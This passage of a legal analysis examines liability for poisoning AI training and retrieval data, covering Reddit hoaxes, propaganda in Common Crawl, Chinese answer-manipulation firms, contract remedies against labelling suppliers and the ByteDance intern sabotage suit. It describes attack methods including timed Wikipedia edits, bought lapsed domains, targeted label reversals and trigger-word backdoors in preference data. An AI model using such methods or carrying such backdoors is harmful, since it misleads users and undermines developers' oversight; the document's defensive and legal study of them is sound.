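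The toolmaker writes software for others to run, as the developers of Nepenthes and the forum add-on did. Publishing a program doesn't transmit anything to an AI company, so liability would normally depend on the toolmaker's knowledge and purpose. In 2017 the American programmer Taylor Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions by selling NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. The program had lawful uses, but Huddleston admitted knowing that some buyers wanted it for hacking.

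That case suggests that a lawful use doesn't always protect a toolmaker, though NanoCore's buyers were plainly committing crimes and it is uncertain whether Poison Fountain's participants are. The forum add-on's description would help both sides in court. Its author writes that the poison will harm a model trained on it, which is evidence of purpose, but also presents the add-on as a measure against misbehaving crawlers. A tarpit maker who wants to waste a crawler's time is in a better position, because the tool can succeed without corrupting a model.

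### The free-speech defence

Poison Fountain's organisers are free to argue that AI is dangerous and that people should resist it. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US government can punish a call to break the law only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawbreaking and it is likely to do so. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to make the leaders of a civil-rights boycott pay for losses caused by peaceful persuasion. But leaders could be liable for unlawful acts they had authorised or directed, and Poison Fountain's organisers supply poisoned data as well as arguing for resistance.

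The poisoned text itself has some claim to First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and confirmed that false statements don't lose protection just because they are false. Someone may, for example, publish a page that gives the wrong radius for the Earth. But the justices distinguished lies that cause a legally recognised harm, such as fraud. It is also difficult to defend material as a contribution to public debate if it was deliberately hidden from the public.

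*Pulte* worried some lawyers because it concerned a protest. Balasubramani (2011) titled his commentary *Email and Phone Advocacy Campaign Can Violate the Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*. The court could largely avoid the free-speech problem because the messages would have blocked the inboxes regardless of their content. In a poisoning case, the harm depends on what the text contains, so a judge would have to address the First Amendment more directly.

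### Civil disobedience and harm to users

Monash University academics argue in an article for Stuff that poisoning might be ethical even where it is illegal. They compare it to the Montgomery bus boycott and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during a labour dispute. In their view, if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval, poisoning could be civil disobedience of the kind the philosopher John Rawls defended.

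Rawls described civil disobedience as a public act by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Other passengers saw Rosa Parks refuse to give up her seat, and the police arrested her. Poison Fountain's organisers, by contrast, conceal their names, and its participants conceal the poison. The salted sugar is a better comparison, and it harms the hotel's guests as well as its owner.

Courts wouldn't accept civil disobedience as a defence. The nearest legal argument is necessity, which excuses a crime that prevents a greater harm. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit denied that defence to people who had disrupted a tax office in protest at US policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity is never available to protesters who break one law to object to another law or policy.

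Whether poisoning works as protest is also uncertain. In 2021 the researchers Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li proposed it as a way for large numbers of people to bargain with technology companies, as MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* explains. Bargaining requires a demand the company can meet. An artist can ask for payment or to be left alone, but Poison Fountain's organisers offer no terms on which they would stop. In the Polish commentary *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that such methods even count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

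The most serious objection is that effective poison will hurt people who use AI. The Monash academics concede that users trust these systems too much and could be misled. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage", and a commenter in the Hacker News thread asked what would happen if somebody died after following corrupted medical advice. Others replied that people shouldn't rely on chatbots for such things, and that the sooner they stop trusting them the better. One argued that making AI worse for a while would give people time to take more effective action against it.

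The argument about time depends on the poison doing enough damage to slow the companies down. A long delay seems unlikely, because they can filter their data more carefully or go back to an earlier version of a model. The poison is more likely to cause a few errors that neither the companies nor users notice. Those errors would hurt users without delaying the companies. They could also lead to a longer sentence, because the maximum for the damage offence rises to twenty years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury.

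## False material planted on other people's platforms

Poison Fountain reaches crawlers mainly through websites whose owners agree to take part. People can also post false material on Reddit or Wikipedia, where anyone can open an account and AI companies already collect what is posted. An AI company usually has no contract with the person who posted the material, and the laws against lying mostly protect people who believed the lie or were its subject.

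### Reddit and the rabies story

People who asked DuckDuckGo's AI search feature in June 2026 whether Donald Trump was dead got the answer that he had died of rabies on 7 June. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a coordinated attack and links it to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. One post claimed that Vice President JD Vance had infected Trump by biting him, and that Vance had also recently died, at the age of 205.

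The posts affected what DuckDuckGo's AI feature retrieved. *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the feature drew on Reddit and later stopped repeating the story. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. That left little time to train a model on the posts, and nobody appears to have shown that any model learned the story.

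Businesses use the same method to sell things. Moderators of a biohacking forum complained that peptide sellers were secretly spamming it so that chatbots would pick up the posts, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that three Cornell researchers found that posts by ordinary users can mislead "deep-research agents", which also rely on retrieval, since they search the web and cite what they find.

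### Pravda's pages in Common Crawl

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. It publishes on its own sites rather than other people's platforms, and gives crawlers a directory of pages to collect. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study by DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, counted 37 of the network's English-language articles in the Common Crawl web archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. One monthly release of the archive holds roughly two billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in the same release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

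DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, but the Pravda count shows only that the material is in an archive from which developers choose training data. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned the material because it used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, and most of the Pravda material is newer. The effect on retrieval is better established, since earlier investigations found that Pravda's articles influenced chatbots through web searches.

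The best evidence about training involves a different Russian source, the state broadcaster RT. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model had therefore almost certainly trained on the text, but this doesn't show that it would tell users the article is true.

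The same test reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have absorbed some of the claims without memorising the wording. A Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. The archived copies that DFRLab checked therefore contained no article text.

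### The Chinese trade in AI answers

Chinese marketing firms sell a service called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which gets a client's product into chatbots' answers. This can be done honestly, by publishing accurate information where chatbots search. On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer-rights programme on CCTV, the state broadcaster, showed a dishonest version. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The insider used GEO software to produce fake articles about the wristband, and chatbots soon began recommending it.

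Accounts of the test differ on its scale. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) mentions just over ten articles and two AI models, which ranked the wristband highly within days. The Chinese technology publication 数据猿 (Datayuan), in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, describes dozens of articles and an effect on many leading models within hours or days. It also warns that such material damages training, but the test showed only a change in live answers, and the speed of that change suggests retrieval rather than training.

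The trade continued after the broadcast. In June, Beijing Youth Daily found GEO firms selling much the same service under blander names such as "source management". A typical firm asks the chatbots about its client before and after the campaign, and considers the job done once they mention the client as intended. Those tests could save a regulator or competitor from having to reconstruct the link between the articles and the chatbots' answers.

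### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

These campaigns have produced much more evidence about retrieval than about training. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) worked out with some precision how an outsider could get material into training data. They studied ten image collections, published as lists of web addresses, that an attacker could poison by buying lapsed domains. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images, which is 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million. For $10,000, the share would have been between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the collection.

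The attack on Wikipedia required good timing but no money. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of its articles, which many developers train on. The program that made them went through the articles in a documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given page. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from the live page soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues, who didn't plant any false edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of articles this way.

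The prices are now mostly of historical interest, because several of the collections' maintainers added checksums after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Checksums are short codes calculated from each picture's contents. A developer who checks them can discard any picture that has changed since the maintainers made the list, though this also discards pictures that a site's owner has merely resized. An old list without checksums is still vulnerable.

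A bigger change is that many chatbots now search the web as they answer. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood this week no longer has to predict when a site will be copied for training data or get the falsehood past a training filter.

### What platform rules forbid and who can enforce them

Reddit prohibits AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events. A spokesperson told AdNews that Reddit had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire". That decision is sensible for human readers, who would recognise a post about a 205-year-old vice president as a joke. But DuckDuckGo's summary repeated the post's claims about the death and its cause and left out the details that made the joke obvious.

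Reddit acts more firmly against commercial spam. It told AdNews that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. It has a financial reason to do so, because it is among the sources chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Wikipedia's terms of use go further than Reddit's policy and forbid posting false content with intent to deceive, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A deceptive edit timed in the way Carlini and colleagues described would breach those terms, but someone who buys a lapsed domain has not agreed to any platform's terms.

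A platform can delete a false post, close the user's account and, in principle, sue the user for breach of contract. A lawsuit is rarely worthwhile, since one such post costs the platform very little money.

The AI company may have lost more, but it isn't a party to the user's agreement. American law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract as a third-party beneficiary. In California, whose law governs Reddit's user agreement, the leading case is *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). An outsider must show three things:

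- it would benefit from the contract;
- giving it that benefit was a motivating purpose of the people who made the contract;
- letting it sue would fit their aims and reasonable expectations.

In that case, a worker who said she had been underpaid tried to enforce her employer's contract with ADP, which ran its payroll. The California Supreme Court ruled against her because the employer had hired ADP to benefit itself, even though employees also gain from accurate payroll work.

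Google, which licenses Reddit's posts, would face the same problem. It benefits when Reddit keeps falsehoods off the site, but Reddit makes its rules mainly for itself and its readers. Google could point out that users accept an agreement saying Reddit may let others use their posts to train AI. But by accepting it, users only permit Reddit to share their posts. They don't promise Google that the posts are true. Someone who joins Reddit to talk about gardening wouldn't expect Google to sue them over a false post. The claim would probably fail.

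Reddit could change this by naming its licensees in the user agreement as entitled to enforce it, but that might drive away some of the users whose posts the licensees are paying for. A licensee could also ask Reddit for a promise about the quality of the data and sue Reddit if it broke that promise.

### Interference with contract

An AI company doesn't need a contract with the poisoner to sue for interference with contract, the tort of deliberately disrupting an agreement between other people. The obvious candidate is Google's $60 million agreement with Reddit. 404 Media's 2024 article *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* describes a Google AI answer that repeated a Reddit user's joke about eating glue.

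Under California law, Google would have to prove a valid contract, the poisoner's knowledge of it, a deliberate act designed to disrupt it, actual disruption and a resulting loss. Knowledge and intent might not be difficult to prove, since members of r/poisonai post there because AI companies use Reddit's data. Disruption is harder to prove, because if Reddit agreed only to supply its users' posts, it has done so even if some of them are false.

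California courts also accept that a person can disrupt a contract by making it more expensive or burdensome to perform. A company that had to pay engineers to find and remove coordinated falsehoods could rely on that rule if the extra work was part of performing the licence. But one member's share of the cost would be tiny, so the company would need to sue the organisers or prove that the members had acted together.

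### Injurious falsehood and defamation

Injurious falsehood covers a false statement that causes someone financial loss, usually by disparaging their goods or business. The speaker must know it is false or not care whether it is true. A coffee-machine maker could sue a competitor who posted invented bad reviews for chatbots to repeat. The maker would normally have to prove specific lost sales, which is difficult when it can't see what people asked the chatbot or what they bought afterwards.

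An AI company has a much weaker claim. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* defines injurious falsehood broadly enough that a lie intended to ruin a model might qualify, whatever the lie is about. Courts have usually read the tort more narrowly. In *Hartford Casualty v. Swift Distribution* (2014), the California Supreme Court said a disparaging statement must specifically refer to the claimant's product or business, and a post about the president's health doesn't refer to DuckDuckGo.

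Defamation law protects the reputation of the person a statement describes. Even Trump would have a weak claim over the rabies story. A New York appeal court held in *Cohen v. New York Times* (1912) that a false report of someone's death isn't libel, because there is no disgrace in dying. The American government couldn't sue over the biolabs story either, because US law doesn't allow libel claims for criticism of government.

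If a planted post accused a private person of fraud, that person would have a much stronger case. The poster might reply that the post was a joke no reasonable reader would believe. But people who publish a defamatory statement can be liable for repetition they intended or should have expected, and a poisoner posts the claim so that a chatbot will repeat it. The joke defense is weaker if the poster expected the chatbot to repeat the accusation without the humor.

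Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US statute from 1996, generally protects Reddit from liability for what its users write. The victim might prefer to sue the AI company, which is easier to find than an anonymous poster and has more money. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports a June 2026 ruling by a Munich court that Google can be directly liable for false AI answers. The ruling is preliminary and concerns summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026). American courts haven't settled whether AI companies are liable for such answers. An AI company that had to pay compensation could try to recover it from the poisoner, and would at least have a definite sum to claim.

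### American false-advertising law

Section 43(a) of the federal Lanham Act lets businesses sue over false statements in commercial advertising. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the claimant must have lost sales or reputation as a direct result of the deception. The claimant need not compete directly with the advertiser, but consumers can't sue under the section. A genuine wristband maker could sue the seller of an American Apollo-9. The members of r/poisonai aren't advertising anything, so the section doesn't cover them.

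An AI company might also sue the wristband seller, arguing that false recommendations damage its reputation. But the Court had in mind customers who take their business elsewhere because the advertising has deceived them, whereas people who abandon a chatbot over a false recommendation usually do so after discovering the truth. Another option is to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair business practices, but private claimants must have lost money or property and can get only restitution or a court order, not damages.

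The Federal Trade Commission has a simpler case against commercial poisoners. Its rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, bans reviews and testimonials from people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-written ones. A knowing violation can cost more than $50,000. A peptide seller that invented satisfied customers on Reddit could break the rule even if no chatbot ever quoted them. Wire fraud also fits a seller better than a protester, because the seller is lying to get customers' money. As of early December 2026, no American regulator or court appears to have penalised anyone specifically for planting false material in AI answers.

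### Penalties and judgments in China

Chinese authorities have gone further. The internet regulator included AI data poisoning in an enforcement campaign in February 2026, and in April the market regulator made manipulating AI recommendations a priority in policing online advertising, according to Datayuan. Since then, authorities have imposed two fines and a court has issued a judgment under unfair-competition law. The details of the fines come from 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) and IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026).

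| Case | Conduct | Main legal ground | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baifu, a Beijing GEO firm (reported June 2026) | Displayed fake awards and published invented figures, including a 49% market share | False promotion | Fine of 50,000 yuan |
| A small GEO firm in Shenzhen (reported October 2026) | Tested what chatbots prefer to quote, then published invented industry ratings | False promotion | Fine of 50,000 yuan |
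| The stock-keeping software dispute in Wuxi (model case, September 2026) | Published AI-written reviews of a competitor's product | General ban on unfair competition | Compensation of 3,000 yuan |

Baifu was fined largely for lying about itself. It had served only 27 companies, promising them a place in the top three or top five of chatbots' answers, and couldn't prove that what it had published for them was true. In its apology, the firm said that the case concerned only its own publicity and that no client had suffered. However, it had spread the invented figures across many websites to improve its own position in AI answers.

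IT之家 adds that the Beijing regulator found Baifu had disrupted the normal operation of AI search products. This finding would be important because it would mean the regulator treated the AI service itself as a victim. But the much fuller account in 每日经济新闻 doesn't mention it, and such disruption is hard to prove, so it is safer to treat Baifu as a false-promotion case.

The general ban applied in the Wuxi case is more flexible. China's Supreme People's Court (2026) says it can be used, with caution, against new kinds of harmful competition. It could matter when a firm publishes statements that are each true but together give a chatbot a misleading picture. In *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026), a law professor at Fudan University proposes judging GEO by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. An accurate but disguised advertisement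 could fail that test.

The competition-law scholars Chen and Zhu would usually put the main responsibility on a client who orders false rankings or knowingly lets a GEO firm invent them. The firm could also be liable, and couldn't excuse itself by saying it only provided the technology. In their view, an AI company isn't automatically liable for quoting a falsehood, but it must deal with illegal content it discovers and can control.

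The fines are small for a business of this kind. Datayuan found GEO packages on sale for 6,000 yuan a year, so nine new clients would cover a fine of 50,000 yuan (about 7,000 US dollars). The law does allow fines of up to 2 million yuan for serious false promotion.

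## Poisoned deliveries of purchased or labelled data

A developer that buys training data has a contract with its supplier, which should make it easier to recover the cost of poisoned data than it would be from people who post false stories on Reddit, with whom AI companies usually have no contract. But the standard terms of data-labelling companies leave most of that cost with the buyer, unless the buyer can prove that the supplier lied.

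In a hypothetical case, a developer in California pays a supplier $500,000 for 100,000 preference comparisons, at $5 each. Each comparison is between two chatbot answers to a dangerous request, and under the instructions annotators should normally choose the safer one. One annotator, hoping to make the chatbot less safe, secretly reverses 1,000 choices, or 1% of the order. The developer trains on the data and discovers the problem seven months later.

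### How much harm a 1% reversal does

The closest experiment is by Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*. They trained reward models, the scoring models used in preference training, on about 102,000 safety comparisons. Reversing a random 1% of the comparisons barely changed the smaller model's score on a safety test, which fell from 92.3 to 91.9. When they instead reversed the 1% that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, the score fell to 79.7. The model's score for ordinary chat stayed at about 89, so a developer that tested only ordinary chat would have missed the drop in safety.

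The annotator couldn't copy this attack exactly, because Shi and colleagues ranked the whole dataset using a model already trained on it. An annotator sees only their own tasks and would have to guess which comparisons matter most. The clearest comparisons may not be the best ones to reverse. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 30% of a more general dataset and found that reversing close calls did far more damage than reversing clear ones.

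Poisoned data can corrupt a reward model without corrupting the chatbot trained with it. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who added the word "SUDO" to dangerous requests and marked the harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to distort the reward model's ratings whenever the word appeared, but the backdoor reached the finished chatbot only when about 5% was poisoned.

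Newer results depend heavily on the training method. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, reversed some comparisons and added a trigger phrase to them. With DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the data made a small model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the phrase, and 2% made it comply with all of them. With a reward model, even poisoning 5% of the data had almost no effect on its own. But *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 30% and 7% on two models after DPO with 10% poisoned comparisons.

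Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, help explain why there is no single dangerous percentage. In their simplified version of DPO, each reversal pushes the training in a fixed direction by at most 2β, where β is a setting the developer chooses. If the attacker needs a total push of size G to reach the behaviour they want, then:

number of reversals ≥ G ÷ 2β

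If β is 0.1 and the required push is 100, the attacker needs at least 500 reversals, and more if the pushes don't all point the right way. The required push is usually smaller when the attacker wants behaviour close to what the clean data would have produced, so making a chatbot slightly more permissive usually takes fewer reversals than changing its behaviour completely.

A thousand well-chosen reversals could plausibly weaken the developer's chatbot, but the developer would have to prove that they did. The best evidence would come from training one copy on the delivered data and another on a corrected version. The developer would also have to consider whether its other data contributed. Sanderson and colleagues got a 100% success rate by poisoning 1% of the comparisons and 0.5% of the refusal examples used in an earlier training stage, although poisoning the refusal examples alone did not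 work. If different suppliers had delivered the two datasets, each could blame the other.

### What the developer could claim

Before any limits in the contract, the developer's possible claims look like this under California law:

| Claim | What the developer must prove | What it normally pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of specification | The order set a standard and the delivery missed it | The cost of putting the work right, plus foreseeable further losses |
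| Express warranty | The supplier made a specific promise about the work and broke it | The same |
| Implied warranty | The law adds a promise of quality to this kind of sale, and the data fell short of it | The difference in value, plus foreseeable further losses |
| Indemnity | Something happened that the supplier had agreed to cover | Whatever the clause lists, often the cost of an outsider's lawsuit |
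| Negligent misrepresentation | The supplier made a false statement without reasonable grounds, and the developer reasonably relied on it | Losses from relying on it, or cancellation and the price back |
| Fraud | The supplier knew the statement was false or didn't care, meant the developer to rely on it, and the developer reasonably did | The same, and possibly punitive damages |

A specification may not help much. If the order requires 98% of the comparisons to follow the instructions, a supplier with a saboteur on its staff can still meet the standard. The standard also permits more wrong comparisons as orders grow, from 2,000 in this order to 20,000 in one ten times larger. This is a problem because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share when someone plants a backdoor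 during fine-tuning.

Honest disagreement between annotators can also hide the reversals. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that annotators agreed with a safety dataset's original labels on only 72.5% of prompts. If the developer's reviewers disagreed with the supplier's annotators as often, they would dispute about 140 of every 500 comparisons they checked, though only about five of the 500 would be deliberate reversals.

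The developer would also have little time to complain. Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), a standard contract from a large data-labelling company, gives the customer five business days to request revisions. The customer accepts the work by missing that deadline or making "productive use" of it, which would presumably include training a model on it.

Appen also warrants for 90 days that its work meets "generally accepted industry standards", but the developer's complaint comes months too late. Even a prompt complaint might fail if the supplier had screened and checked its annotators as carefully as its competitors do. Other suppliers have promised less. An older version of Toloka's *Terms of Use* offered only "reasonable efforts" to find the right combination of labelling. Scale AI's *Master Software and Services Agreement* (2022), which the company replaced that December, provided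 the output "as is" with no warranty of accuracy.

Implied warranties, the promises American sales law adds to sales of goods, are unlikely to protect a buyer of poisoned data. Labelling is mostly a service, so a court may decide that they don't apply. Appen and Scale AI also both disclaim them, which the law generally allows if the wording is clear and conspicuous.

Indemnities give developers limited protection. Appen's covers lawsuits by outsiders who say Appen's work infringes their intellectual property. It doesn't cover the developer's own costs, or a lawsuit by someone hurt after the developer's chatbot gave dangerous advice. Scale AI's 2022 terms required the customer to indemnify Scale AI against outsiders' claims arising from the customer's use of the labels.

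### How the retraining bill goes unpaid

Suppose the developer spends $200,000 finding and replacing the reversed comparisons and $2 million retraining and retesting the chatbot, and loses $800,000 in sales while the chatbot is offline. Its total loss is $3 million. The loss could be larger. Musser and colleagues note that retraining may reduce a model's overall performance and that some flaws can't be fixed at all.

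Appen's contract limits what the developer can recover in three ways. If Appen breaches the warranty, it only has to redo the work or, if it can't, refund the fees for the faulty part. The contract also excludes consequential loss, meaning loss that results from how the developer used the faulty work. It caps Appen's total liability at what the developer paid under the order in the preceding twelve months.

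The cost of replacing a wrong label is a direct loss, but the cost of retraining a chatbot that learned from it is probably a consequential one. The developer could object that both sides knew what the labels were for. That knowledge makes the retraining cost foreseeable, but a clause excluding consequential losses is meant to cover foreseeable ones.

| If this were the only limit | Most the developer could recover | Left unpaid |
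| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund for the 1,000 reversed comparisons | $5,000 | $2,995,000 |
| No consequential loss | $200,000 | $2,800,000 |
| Cap equal to the price of the order | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| No limit | $3,000,000 | Nothing |

With all three limits in place, the developer would get $5,000 or 1,000 new labels, and after seven months it might get nothing. A court might set aside the redo-or-refund clause because new labels are of little use to a developer that has already trained on the wrong ones, but the exclusion and the cap could still apply. Scale AI's 2022 terms kept its other limits in force even if a narrower remedy had "failed of its essential purpose". They also excluded losses, direct or indirect, from "any data inaccuracy" and capped liability at six months' fees. If the developer had paid in ten monthly instalments of $50,000, that cap would be no more than $300,000.

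Courts generally enforce such limits between businesses. The limits make commercial sense because a supplier making a small profit on a $500,000 order can't afford to insure every model its customers build.

### Why fraud is different

The developer might try to avoid these limits by suing the supplier for negligence, since better checks could have caught the annotator. The economic loss rule, which bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, would probably defeat the claim. Courts generally limit a disappointed buyer to its remedies under the contract, because the two sides could have agreed who would bear the risk and adjusted the price. The rule doesn't apply to damage to property other than what the buyer purchased, so the developer could argue that the labels had damaged its model. No court appears to have accepted this argument for a trained model.

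The rule does not always bar fraud claims, because people have a duty not to lie whether or not they have a contract. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), Dana supplied clutches that help a helicopter land safely if it loses power. Dana began making one part of the clutches harder than the specification allowed but kept certifying that they complied. Robinson spent about $1.5 million tracing and replacing them. The California Supreme Court allowed the fraud claim even though the loss was purely financial.

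The court limited that decision to false statements that also expose the buyer to liability to others. Anyone hurt in a crash could have sued Robinson. A developer whose chatbot gives people dangerous instructions could argue that it faces similar liability.

Fraud may also defeat the liability cap. California Civil Code § 1668 bars parties from contracting out of liability for their own fraud or wilful injury, and this applies to partial limits as well as complete exemptions. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this for wilful injury in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), but said companies can still limit their liability for a simple breach of contract.

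In the hypothetical case, though, it was the annotator who lied. Appen's contract describes its annotators as independent contractors, and a company usually isn't liable for their wrongs. An employer can be liable for an employee's fraud, but the supplier could argue that sabotage was not part of the job. It could also argue that § 1668 covers only a company's own fraud, so the cap still applies to fraud by someone else.

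The developer's position would be much stronger if the supplier itself had lied, for example if a manager there had noticed that one annotator kept choosing dangerous answers but still told the developer that two people checked every comparison. If the manager had repeated that claim without finding out whether it was true, the developer might prove negligent misrepresentation, but the economic loss rule and the cap would be harder to avoid.

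The developer could also sue the annotator. They probably have no contract, since annotators typically sign up with the labelling company, as under Toloka's terms. Fraud doesn't require a contract. However, a preference is an opinion, so the developer would have to show that the annotator didn't really hold it.

A few strange choices wouldn't be enough to prove that a labeller poisoned the data deliberately, because ratings can vary widely without sabotage. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes harm ratings that differed by 100 points when the same dangerous content was worded differently. A message admitting the plan would be much better evidence, as would careful work on most topics combined with consistent reversals on one. Even with such evidence, a labeller who earns a few dollars per task is unlikely to be able to pay $3 million in damages.

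### Free datasets

A developer that trains on free data usually has no supplier to claim against. Common Crawl applies "as few restrictions as possible" to its web archive, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. But its terms of use require users to "indemnify, defend and hold harmless" the organisation, so a user may have to pay Common Crawl's costs.

Free preference data comes on similar terms. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Rando and Tramèr poisoned in their experiment, under the MIT licence, which provides material "as is" and without warranty. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another widely used preference dataset, that nobody found until months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Developers who had already trained on the data would have had no obvious way to recover their costs. If someone had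 deliberately uploaded false data, developers might have a fraud claim against that person, provided they could identify them.

### Clauses that would change the result

A buyer on standard terms can expect little more than replacement labels, so a developer that wants more protection has to negotiate for it. A good start would be to have the supplier attach a permanent number to each annotator's work and keep the real names itself. If a saboteur labelled 2,000 comparisons and reversed half of them, reviewers who normally agree with an honest annotator 72.5% of the time would agree with the saboteur only about 50% of the time. Checking 100 of that person's comparisons would probably reveal the difference, whereas a random check of the whole order would not.

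A provenance statement would record who labelled each batch, when they did it, what instructions they followed and how the work was checked. If the supplier signed it knowing it was false, the developer would have a specific lie to sue over, much like Dana's certificates. Audit rights would let the developer inspect the supplier's quality scores and internal messages, which might show what its managers knew.

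*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how a compromised training platform could reverse the labels on a chosen topic after the data arrives. A sealed copy of the original delivery would help to show whether the labels were reversed before or after it arrived. Without one, a supplier could blame the platform.

A time-stamped record of the annotators' original choices would be more reliable than their memories. Wu secretly swapped some of the answers that 50 people had chosen and asked them to explain their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

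None of these clauses alone covers the cost of retraining. To cover it, the contract should make the supplier responsible for deliberate corruption by anyone working on the order, including contractors, and list retraining as a recoverable cost. The warranty should last long enough for the developer to train and test the model, and training on the data shouldn't count as final acceptance. If liability were capped at five times the price, the developer would recover $2.5 million of its $3 million loss.

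The supplier would probably charge more for this, and might insist that the developer take its own precautions. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai propose removing the comparisons whose reversal would affect training most, without trying to identify the reversed ones. Here the developer might discard 1,000 comparisons, worth $5,000. But it would lose some of its most informative data, and Yang and colleagues have tested the method mainly on simplified models.

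## ByteDance v. Tian Keyu: sabotage by an insider

Unlike a data labeller, who can corrupt only the work they hand in, someone who can log in to a developer's computers may be able to change the training software, the model or a colleague's experiments. The best-known lawsuit over such tampering is against Tian Keyu, a graduate student who interned at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Chinese media call it a "poisoning" case, although Tian admits only to stopping another intern's programs, and most of the other allegations concern software, not data.

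### From dismissal to appeal

ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024. Rumours then spread that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and had cost over $10 million. In October the company called these figures seriously exaggerated. It confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project's training jobs, but said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*.

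In a notice to all staff on 5 November, ByteDance said that Tian was unhappy with how his team allocated its resources and had attacked training jobs in June and July by writing and altering code. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) quotes the notice.

ByteDance had at first left any further discipline to Tian's university. Unnamed insiders told iFeng (*被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 2026) that the company decided to sue because Tian kept denying responsibility and had complained to the police that he was being slandered. A district court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November 2024. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern for so much is unusual in China.

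The first-instance judgment doesn't appear to be public. According to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw a ruling that ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. The court rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its request for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending on 16 October 2026, according to iFeng's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

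### What Tian admits and what his colleagues allege

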